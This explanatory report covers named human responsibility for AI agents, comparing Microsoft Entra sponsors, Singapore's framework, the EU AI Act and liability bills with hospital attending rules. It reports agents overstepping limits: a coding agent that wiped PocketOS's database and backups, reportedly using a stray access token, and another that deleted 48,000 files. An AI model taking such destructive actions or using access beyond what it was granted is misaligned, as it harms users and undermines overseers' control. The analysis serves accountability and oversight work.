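# Assigning named human responsibility for AI agents: lessons from clinical practice

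## What naming one responsible person means

A single-owner scheme is a rule that one identified person, the named owner, answers for a patient, a task or an AI agent, however many others share the work. Hospitals have long assigned each inpatient to one named senior doctor. Companies and governments increasingly want the same for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Naming an owner is meant to ensure that someone knows the agent is theirs and looks after it, but it may make no difference until something goes wrong, and then only determine who takes the blame.

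### One deleted record

An invented example shows how much the phrase "responsible person" can cover. A manager at an insurance broker asks an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records by Monday. The agent assigns the search for duplicates to a second agent and the deletions to a third. Some weeks earlier, an engineer had given the third agent permission to delete customer records for another project, and nobody had withdrawn it. An outside vendor supplies the model that all three agents run on. The second agent lists a father and son who share a name and address as one person, and the third deletes the son's record. The son finds out after a fire, when the broker has no record of his policy.

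In a distributed workflow like this one, several people, teams or agents each do only part of the work. If the son asks who was responsible, he could mean at least four things, and they point to different people.

He may mean the duty to act beforehand. Revoking the old permission seems to have been the engineer's duty. Someone also should have read the list of matches before the deletions began, but if the broker never told anyone to read it, that duty may have belonged to nobody.

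Authority is the recognised power to change, stop or redirect the work. The manager could have cancelled the job but could not change the agents' permissions. The engineer could have changed them in a minute but did not know the job was running. Only the vendor could alter the model. Authority was also divided among the agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the agent that assigns the work has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while the agent that does the work controls the action but lacks the wider context. In this case, the third agent received a list of records with no information about fathers and sons.

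Accountability is the duty to explain to somebody what happened and to face consequences for it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition includes a forum with the right to question and judge. At the broker, the forum is probably a director, and the manager, who set the goal, is the person most likely to have to answer to it.

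Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or to be punished for it. The son would most likely claim against the broker as a company. The broker might then claim against the vendor, but the contract would probably block that claim. Farrag and Saber read eighteen policy documents from seven providers of AI coding tools, and with few exceptions the terms made the customer responsible for checking the output and for the consequences of using it. They also compared the terms with the product manuals. The terms of Cursor, one of the tools, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that can assess a code change and record an approval. In the documentation for four tools, they found no record showing that anyone had done the checking the terms require. They studied what vendors publish, so their results are only weak evidence of how teams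 behave. The customer in these contracts is ordinarily a company, and the terms don't make any particular employee responsible.

A single-owner scheme identifies the accountable employee. The broker could settle accountability in an afternoon by writing the manager's name in a register. But the manager still could not change a permission, and the son would still claim against the company. Giving the manager the power to intervene, and the time to use it, would take separate decisions.

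A real deletion in April 2026 set off a quarrel along these lines. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, a coding agent destroyed the live database and backups of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool, the model behind it and the cloud provider. People online blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The loss seems to have been temporary, according to *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which does not name the company but describes a matching case.

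The reports differ on whether anyone gave the agent the power to delete, which matters for authority. TechSpot wrote that PocketOS let the agent operate with access to live systems, which would mean somebody granted that power. In a commentary, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) wrote that the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a credential problem and used an access token it found in an unrelated file. If so, nobody granted the power, at least not knowingly.

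### The problem of many hands

Crane and his critics could each point to something someone else had done. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 2014, the online edition of a 1980 article), he observed that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. He thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person separately.

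In the chapter *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a person is responsible for an outcome if they pass a causal test and a test of choice. They pass the causal test if the outcome would not have happened but for what they did or failed to do. They pass the test of choice if they could have done otherwise, which ignorance or compulsion may rule out.

The broker's manager and engineer both pass the causal test, and both will say that they did not know. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable. An engineer who leaves a deletion permission in place has little excuse under this rule. Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, because everyone involved could use it, and then nobody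 would be responsible.

Even after an investigator has given everyone their share of responsibility, the shares can look small beside an oil spill or a financial crisis. Thompson therefore argues that an organisation should name overseers in advance and make them responsible for monitoring how it arranges its work, and for changing the arrangement or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, "we will know whom to blame", even if many people contributed to the disaster. He also criticises inquiries that name nobody. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame. Thompson understood the politics of that choice but thought it made the report a poorer guide for later decision makers.

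Thompson makes a serious argument for naming a responsible person, but the role is narrower than in most single-owner schemes, because his overseer answers for the structure of the work rather than for each result. He wants overseers to be independent and to know the organisation well, and he concedes that these requirements conflict, since much of that knowledge comes from friendships with colleagues inside it. He also wants new posts for overseers, whereas a company might prefer to add the duty to an existing job.

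The problem of many hands makes an investigator's work harder after something has gone wrong. Diffusion of responsibility does harm earlier, because each person tends to do less when others could also act. The manager assumes that the engineer has limited what the agents can touch, the engineer assumes that the manager will read the list, and neither assumption is foolish. "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it," Thompson writes. He offers this as a warning, without an experiment behind it. If he is right, the check should happen more often when one named person has the job, because that person can no longer count on somebody else to do it.

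### The moral crumple zone

The case against naming one person comes largely from accidents with automated machinery. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they are blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish describes, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

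One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Valves that should have let the backup water through had been closed since a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators also could not read the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

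Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish does not say that the operators were blameless. Their actions made the accident worse, so they meet Thompson's causal test. The case against them is much weaker on the test of choice, because the control room gave them wrong information and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running.

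Elish closely reads press coverage and official reports on a handful of accidents, which shows that crumple zones occur but not how often. She also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, but the technicians escaped blame. Elish points out that they could not see the malfunction, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form soonest after a sudden, well-publicised failure, when reporters and officials want a cause at once. Companies can want one too. Amazon, for example, attributed an AI-related outage to "user error".

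A naming rule can create a crumple zone by law, making one person responsible for a system they only partly control. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. Elish argues that the pilot remained responsible even as control came to be shared. She accepts that automation made flying much safer, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society as people can. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

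Scapegoating means blaming a person who lacked the means to prevent the harm, while leaving the causes that others control uncorrected. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the design of the system creates the position, regardless of who fills it. Three Mile Island fits only part of this definition of scapegoating. The operators took much of the blame, but one of the commission's central recommendations concerned the design of controls for human use, so a cause that others controlled did get attention.

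### Hospitals as a comparison

Three clinical terms recur in the evidence. The attending of record is the senior clinician the hospital lists as responsible for a patient's overall care. The British equivalent is the responsible consultant. A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training who treats patients under an attending's supervision. A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient or task from one person or agent to another.

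Many people share the work of hospital care, but one named doctor, the attending, is responsible for the patient. Doctors from several specialties, nurses and pharmacists treat the same patient, staff change with each shift, and a missed step can kill. The attending is at home during much of this care, roughly like someone who answers for an agent running overnight. Hospitals also record deaths and delayed results, so researchers can check whether naming a responsible person made any difference. The records for coding agents are thinner. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub, the code-hosting platform, keeps its log of reviews for 180 days and that the log does not record whether the reviewer approved the change.

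The named owner of an AI agent resembles an attending physician supervising a resident, in that both answer for work they mostly do not see. The two cases differ after a mistake. A resident usually learns from it, and the attending can do the teaching. The owner of an agent can rewrite its instructions or narrow its access, but the model belongs to the vendor, who need not change it after one customer's accident. A resident also holds a licence that an outside body can take away, and answers for their own part in an error. Some of the blame may therefore rest with the resident, whereas an agent cannot relieve its owner of any.

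Punishing a wrongdoer requires being able to find them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that people have bodies, names and government identity documents, and that agents would need a substitute, such as an official registration or a cryptographic identity. They think this could work, and suggest that a court might take an agent's money or impound its software, much as courts have long been able to seize a ship whose owner is out of reach. American regulators seem to be holding people responsible for now. According to Brinsa, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

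The copying and speed of AI agents have no real clinical counterpart. A company can run a thousand copies of one agent, all with the same flaw, whereas a thousand residents would make different mistakes. An attending can read a resident's orders in the morning and still reverse many of them. But the headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, too fast for anyone to read even their names.

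Two questions apply to any scheme that makes one person responsible for a patient or an AI agent. The first is whether naming that person changed what happened to patients or users. The second is whether the person blamed for a harm had the information, authority and time to prevent it. The answers can differ, since a rule might save lives on average and still punish a doctor who could not have prevented the harm.

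Testing whether naming a responsible person improves outcomes requires a comparison with similar places or periods that lacked the rule. If a hospital assigns an attending to every patient and has a low death rate, that is not enough to conclude that naming the attending contributed to it. Deciding whether the named person is to blame requires reconstructing what they could see and do, and the answer depends heavily on how far back the reconstruction goes. No owner could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, but before that day someone could have secured the access token or kept the backups somewhere else.

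## Rules that give each AI agent a named person

Microsoft requires anyone who creates an identity for an AI agent in Entra Agent ID to name a sponsor. It describes the sponsor as a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose, for reviewing its access and for deciding whether to keep it in service. Entra Agent ID is an addition to Entra, a service many companies use to manage employees' accounts and decide what each account can open. It gives agents their own identities, so that the logs show which agent signed in and an administrator can block that agent alone.

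The sponsor is the named owner in the sense used so far. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, a role that a company can leave empty. Microsoft argues that without people in both roles, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or behaves oddly during a security incident.

### Who becomes the sponsor

A person who creates an agent automatically becomes its sponsor unless they name a colleague instead. Microsoft exempts users with administrator roles in Agent ID from this rule, so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up. When software creates an agent with no user involved, the software has to specify a sponsor.

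This default affects many agents because they get their identities early. According to Simform, a consultancy that sells help with such projects, Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio gives each agent an identity at creation, before anyone has reviewed or published it. Simform found no documented setting that would let a company choose a different default sponsor for all new agents. An analyst who tries out three designs and abandons two would be the sponsor of all three. The analyst would at least know what the agents were for, which an executive picked from an organisation chart might not. But building an agent doesn't give the analyst authority over the department that comes to depend on it. Microsoft expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them, so someone has to remember to change the named sponsor.

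Microsoft allows a sponsor to be a group instead of a single person, and every member of the group then has the sponsor's rights. One agent can have up to 100 sponsors, of which no more than five can be groups. The group can be a Microsoft 365 group or a dynamic group, whose members the software selects by rule, for example everyone in the claims department. Fixed-membership security groups and groups that can hold administrator roles do not qualify.

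Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), which calls sponsors "a critical attribution mechanism", explains that administrators need to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent, and the permitted groups are faster to look up. This doesn't address whether forty people look after an agent as well as one person does, and diffusion of responsibility gives some reason to doubt it. One clear advantage of a group is that it remains the sponsor when a member resigns. However, a person who joins a dynamic group may have to wait up to 24 hours before the sponsor's powers work, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

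A company that wants one accountable person per agent can still name one employee and no groups, but the software does not require it to.

### What the sponsor can stop

Microsoft separates the person who answers for an agent from the person who can reconfigure it. It also has an optional third role, the manager, for placing an agent within the company's hierarchy.

| Role | Required | Can disable the agent | Can re-enable it | Can change its settings |
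|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Owner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | No | No | No | No |

Sponsors can also replace themselves with other sponsors, or delete the agent with a deletion that an owner or administrator can reverse. Microsoft's documentation used to list re-enabling agents among sponsors' powers as well. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a third-party tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records the correction in September 2026. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

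If the insurance broker's manager had been the sponsor of the agent that deleted the son's record, the manager could have switched that agent off, which is more authority than the invented example gave them. But only an owner, if the agent had one, or an administrator could have removed the old deletion permission and left the rest of the agent working.

Entra also lets a company grant access in packages that expire. As the end date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can either request an extension, which needs fresh approval, or let the access lapse. Access also ends if the sponsor ignores the notice. If the engineer had granted the deletion right this way, it might well have run out before Monday.

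A sponsor's main power is to stop an agent, but one who isn't sure that anything is wrong may hesitate to halt work that colleagues are waiting for, because stopping an agent takes one person and restarting it takes two. Microsoft restricts sponsors because it follows the ordinary security practice of giving everyone as few technical powers as possible. During a security incident, it also expects sponsors to judge whether an agent's behaviour is normal and to authorise a suspension or a change of permissions. Entra does not test whether sponsors understand the agent's behaviour well enough to do this.

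Administrators can act more broadly than sponsors, by disabling every agent built from one template or blocking all agents in the organisation. Microsoft warns in *Manage agent identities in your organization* that a total block can break existing services and push teams towards identities that are harder to trace.

### When the sponsor leaves

According to the same guide, Entra automatically passes the sponsor role to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the organisation. But on other pages, Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that an administrator selects when building a workflow for employees who move or leave. The task requires the departing employee to have a manager on record.

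Simform treats the second description as accurate and concludes that sponsorship moves only if the company has set up the workflow. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and resigns in September. If nobody set up the workflow, or the directory lists no manager for her, the agent keeps running under a former employee's name.

Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns of a different failure. The role passes to the manager automatically, but nobody tells the manager unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps working with the same permissions, and "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

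These accounts conflict on whether a company has to arrange the transfer. If Simform is right, the register lists the wrong person, whereas under the other account it lists the right person, who doesn't know they are now the sponsor. An auditor would probably prefer the second case because every agent has a current employee listed, but the agent gets no more supervision than in the first. If the agent then did harm, the new sponsor could plead ignorance, which would be a good excuse under Thompson's test unless they should have known to check. Hospitals face a similar problem whenever a patient passes from one doctor to another.

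Microsoft is testing ways to catch neglected agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, from the same third-party tracker, describes preview policies that let a company set a minimum number of sponsors and require people to reconfirm their agents periodically. Under another preview policy, which an administrator must enable, the system notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The notices go to the agent's technical owners. Microsoft does not require an agent to have any, but an administrator can name someone else to receive the notices. The system shuts the agent down even if nobody reads them. This policy would not have helped the broker's customer, because that agent was active.

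### Departments and use cases in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets a looser standard for who must be responsible for an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, each agent should have a unique identity that a central system issues and tracks. The company should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and only the first of these options names a person.

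If the broker followed this advice, it could link the agent that deleted the record to the agent that assigned the work, and link that agent to the manager. An investigator could then quickly trace the deletion to the manager. These links would not lead to the engineer, who supplied the permission but not the task. To cover permissions, IMDA separately advises recording each delegation of authority, limiting it to a period or a session, and not letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA also concedes that present systems, which are designed for a single individual behind each login, work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents.

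IMDA divides the duties within a company among its teams. Senior decision makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set the minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the usage policies and report faults. Such a list reduces one part of the problem of many hands, since a team can no longer say that a duty on its list belonged to somebody else, but it doesn't specify who in the team has to act.

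The professional services firm PwC Singapore adds a named role to such a division. Its system for drafting parts of internal reports uses three agents, mostly in sequence. A technology risk team advises on risks and controls. The firm's AI Factory unit builds and maintains the system and watches for changes in the underlying models. Users check the drafts for accuracy and completeness before relying on them. A use-case owner sits above these groups, confirms that the firm has a legitimate need for the system, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight.

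PwC's owner is responsible for a use of AI, so at the broker one owner would have been responsible for all three agents. The owner of "removing duplicate customers" would have had reason to ask who reads the list of matches before the deletions begin, while the sponsors of three separate agents might each have found nothing wrong with their own agent. The role also resembles the overseer Thompson wants, because it covers how the work is arranged as well as its results. But the owner probably comes from the business that wanted the system, and would then lack the independence Thompson asks for.

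IMDA also advises companies to check whether their human reviewers are properly examining agents' proposed actions. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change these actions and how long they take to decide. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of other reviewers.

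These measurements go beyond recording a name, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and ten are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects those ten has an override rate of 1%. A reviewer who rejects ten at random has the same rate but misses nearly all the errors. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company would have to know which actions were wrong, perhaps by planting known mistakes among the requests.

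Some companies reserve human judgment for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how severe an error could be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix before it is carried out. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to permissions. For emergencies, IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable.

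### The EU's requirement of competence and authority

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign human oversight to natural persons who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A department or another agent would therefore not be enough. A deployer may divide the oversight among several people and need not single out one of them.

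The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, whether or not they are agents. The broker's duplicate search would probably fall outside it. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys.

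A company could not comply with this rule by naming a manager who had no power to intervene. Entra guarantees that sponsors can turn their agents off, but it doesn't check whether they have the training or time to monitor them. The EU rule also leaves the legal risk mainly with the organisation, since the Act fines the deployer for breaking Article 26. An employer could still discipline the overseer, so the article reduces the danger of a moral crumple zone without removing it.

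### Tracing an agent back to a person

In December 2023, OpenAI proposed something close to agent registration in its paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. OpenAI distinguishes the developer of the model, the company that deploys it in a product and the user who gives it a task, and argues that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. A company can be such an entity, so the proposal does not require naming an individual. An AI laboratory that runs agents on its own research is both developer and deployer, and it could meet this standard as a company without saying which employee is responsible for which agent.

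The paper also suggests giving each running agent an identifier that leads back to the user it acts for, much as a business registration leads back to a business. This is partly meant to deter harm, since people may take more care if others can trace the harm to them.

An identifier shows whose agent it is, and a signed credential can also show what that person allowed it to do. IMDA describes an example at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues the agent a credential, valid only for that cycle, that sets out which employee records it can open, which contribution rates apply and what limits govern expense claims.

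A credential of this kind would have helped to settle whether anybody gave PocketOS's coding agent the power to delete, because a signed list of its permissions would have been on file. The signature cannot show that the director thought carefully about the limits, and a director who signs the same form every month may stop reading it. A credential also does not protect a system that accepts some other key, such as the stray access token in Brinsa's account.

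### Making developers pay

A rule that names an employee at the broker does nothing to make the vendor improve its model. Several American proposals would instead penalize the vendor for breaking safety rules or hold it liable for harm.

Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. A later discussion draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Another House Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make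 it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Congress has not passed either bill.

The son in the broker example is a third party of this kind. He has no contract with the vendor and never agreed to its terms. He would have difficulty proving causation, because it was not the vendor who left the old permission in place or failed to read the list of matches.

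A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American advocacy group, would let a court divide the responsibility. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless someone else has substantially and unforeseeably altered it. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which ordinarily means the injured person can collect the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Each party's share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The broker would probably bear a large share for the permission and the unread list, and the vendor some share if the model was defective.

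The bill would also void contracts through which a developer passes its liability to other businesses. A clause in the terms of service would then no longer be enough to defeat the broker's claim against the vendor. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute argues that such contracts push liability onto companies with little ability to test or safeguard the models. Farrag and Saber's reading of the vendors' terms supports the claim that the contracts push liability onto other companies, at least for coding tools.

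That second bill is stricter, but it applies only to catastrophic harms. A victim would not need to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Because of the last point, a developer could not easily use a named owner as a moral crumple zone, defeating a claim by pointing to the employee who was supposed to be supervising.

Other lawmakers would shield developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act also offered developers a shield in return for disclosures about their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). If developers are shielded, injured people will seek compensation from whoever is left,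 usually the company using the agent. That company then has more reason to argue that one of its employees ignored the rules.

US senators have also debated a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It is unclear what would count as proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

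Developer liability and named owners are compatible, and each covers problems the other does not. A vendor can correct a flaw in every copy of its model, but it cannot know that an engineer at one broker forgot to withdraw a permission. If the law made the vendor pay for everything, the broker would have less reason to remove outdated permissions.

### Evidence on incidents

The promoters of these schemes have not shown that naming a person reduces incidents. In a post promoting Agent ID, Microsoft reports that customers see agents appearing in their systems without clear accountability, and that 80% of leaders in its own study said agent use had grown over the past year. These findings suggest a need for better records, but the post gives no incident counts for agents with and without a sponsor. PwC's case study describes who does what but doesn't report whether any errors were caught or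 missed.

Simform reports that from July 2026 every new agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio must have an Agent ID, and therefore a sponsor, while older agents could keep an earlier kind of registration. A researcher with access to the records could compare the two groups, though the older agents would differ in other ways too. The opportunity for this comparison is shrinking, because Microsoft began moving the older agents to the new system automatically in September. Recorded incidents might rise among agents with sponsors, since a company that can tell its agents apart will notice more of what they do.

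## The attending-of-record rule in hospitals

Two sets of rules put a doctor in charge of each patient in an American teaching hospital. Federal regulations set the conditions for hospitals to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and a private accreditor sets the conditions for training residents. Neither set now requires one named attending to be responsible for a patient from admission to discharge, though British guidance from 2014 comes closer to doing so.

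### Medicare's conditions

The Medicare rule, section 482.12(c) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), requires a hospital's governing body, usually a board, to ensure that every Medicare patient is under the care of a doctor or one of a few other practitioners, such as a dentist or podiatrist. The doctor may delegate tasks to other qualified staff as far as state law allows.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also covers patients who might otherwise have no doctor. Some states let midwives or nurse practitioners admit patients, but a doctor must still have those patients under their care. A doctor must be on duty or on call at all times. A doctor must also be responsible for any medical or psychiatric problem that the admitting practitioner is not qualified to treat, including one that develops during the stay. If a dental surgeon admits a man for a jaw operation and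 he has chest pains that night, a doctor should already be responsible for treating them.

The section doesn't require that the same doctor stay in charge throughout or that anyone tell the patient the doctor's name.

The attending-of-record rule is stricter about competence than Entra, which accepts whichever employee created the agent. According to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary by an association for the staff who check doctors' credentials, the responsible practitioner must hold privileges at the hospital or work directly under a member of its medical staff. Privileges are the hospital's permission to give particular kinds of care, and a practitioner has to stay within them. The hospital's board sets the criteria for granting them and remains responsible for the quality of care.

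Separate rules require medical records to identify who did each piece of the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), every entry must be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The practitioner who gives an order must authenticate it promptly, though another practitioner responsible for the patient may sometimes do so instead. An investigator can look up who ordered a drug at three in the morning without asking the attending. A similar record at the insurance broker would have identified the engineer who granted the deletion permission as well as the manager who set the goal.

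Federal inspectors are supposed to verify that an assigned doctor is responsible for each patient and is actually monitoring the care. Few of the rules for AI agents include a check that the responsible person is actually monitoring the agent. The closest is probably Singapore's advice that companies track how quickly their human reviewers decide and how often they reject an agent's proposals.

### The accreditor's changing wording

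People who cite hospitals as a model of single ownership often have in mind a sentence from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residency programmes. The sentence describes an identifiable attending who is "responsible and accountable" for the patient's care, but it now has somewhat less force than it once did.

Under requirement VI.A.2.a).(1) in ACGME's *Common Program Requirements Section VI Implementation Dates* (2017), each patient "must" have an identifiable attending with suitable credentials and privileges. ACGME listed this among the requirements for which it could issue a citation, a formal finding that a programme does not comply.

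The version in force since July 2026, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), has a different requirement in the corresponding place, numbered 6.5. Residents and faculty members must tell each patient their roles when they provide direct care, and this information must be available to the patient and the rest of the team. The sentence about the attending is now in an explanatory box below the requirement, with "must" changed to "will". ACGME's *Guide to the Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2025) states that the text in these boxes is "not citable". A nearby italic passage is not citable either. It describes the attending as "ultimately responsible" and adds that every physician shares in the responsibility for their own efforts.

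The guide makes this less clear by restating the boxed sentence with a "must" and assigning the attending to each resident instead of each patient. But it also states that nothing in it is an additional requirement. ACGME can therefore cite a programme whose doctors don't explain their roles, but apparently not one that merely lacks an identifiable attending.

This probably changes little on the wards, because Medicare still requires a doctor for each of its patients, and the binding supervision requirements only make sense if there is a supervising physician. But it weakens the argument that AI companies should name an owner because hospital accreditors insist on one.

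ACGME has proposed a further revision for July 2028 that would go in the same direction. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026) removes the explanatory boxes, and the new guidance on supervision does not repeat the sentence. Each programme would instead have to keep and follow a written supervision policy. The policy would define how the programme judges whether a resident is ready to act with some independence, how supervisors delegate care, when residents must contact them about a patient, and when direct supervision is necessary. A company could write a similar policy for its agents, because naming a sponsor in a register doesn't establish which events need the sponsor's attention.

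### Levels of supervision

The ACGME distinguishes three levels of supervision that differ in when the supervisor sees the work, such as a resident putting a line into a vein in a patient's neck.

- Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the procedure, or watches as it happens over a video link if the specialty permits that.
- Under indirect supervision, the physician isn't watching but is immediately available to advise, and can come and supervise directly.
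- Under oversight, the physician reviews the procedure afterwards and gives feedback.

First-year residents must begin under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the patient as well as the resident. The same resident might work under indirect supervision with a stable patient but have an attending present with a fragile one.

Many companies supervise agents in roughly these three ways, although they rarely use the terms. An engineer who approves each command before the agent runs it provides direct supervision. Someone who reads the log the next morning provides oversight, which is adequate if the mistakes are reversible. The broker's agent didn't have even oversight when it deleted the son's record, as nobody looked until he made a claim.

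A resident gains authority only when the programme director and faculty grant it, not simply by spending another year in the hospital. The director evaluates each resident against specific criteria, guided by the ACGME Milestones, which describe the expected progress in each specialty. Evaluators include colleagues, patients and other staff. A committee with at least three faculty members reviews the evaluations at least twice a year and advises the director. Attendings then delegate parts of a patient's care according to the patient's needs and the resident's skills.

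ACGME also requires each resident to know the limits of their authority and when they may act with conditional independence, which it defines as graded responsibility with defined oversight. Programmes must specify when a resident has to call the supervisor. An agent's permissions or instructions can set limits of this kind, but the broker's third agent had a permission wider than its task required and no instruction to ask about doubtful matches.

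Senior residents often supervise junior ones, so an attending may answer for an order that one trainee gave and another approved. The sponsor of an agent that directs other agents is in a similar position. But the attending has some say in how independent each trainee becomes, and has usually worked with both of them.

Supervisors can also supervise too closely. Because advanced residents will soon have to practise alone, ACGME warns against "over-supervision", in which they are not allowed to make decisions they are capable of making. A hospital accepts some risk to present patients for the sake of future ones. A company has no comparable duty to give an agent practice, and mostly relaxes its supervision to gain speed and save on staff.

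The system depends on attendings knowing their residents, but short assignments make this harder. According to ACGME, supervising faculty are commonly assigned for one week, and sometimes for only two or three days. It advises programmes to avoid such brief assignments where possible, citing 2011 research as showing that they harm patient care. Requirement 6.11, which is binding, makes programmes keep supervisors in place long enough to assess each resident. An attending who arrived on Monday can be correctly named in every patient's record on Tuesday and still have little idea which residents need close supervision.

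### The British responsible consultant

The British guidance followed a public inquiry, led by Sir Robert Francis, into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England. His 2013 report recommended that hospitals identify a senior clinician in charge of each patient's case, so that patients and their supporters would know who that was. The health secretary wanted a consultant and a nurse with their "name over the bed", and asked the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the medical specialties, to work out how to do this.

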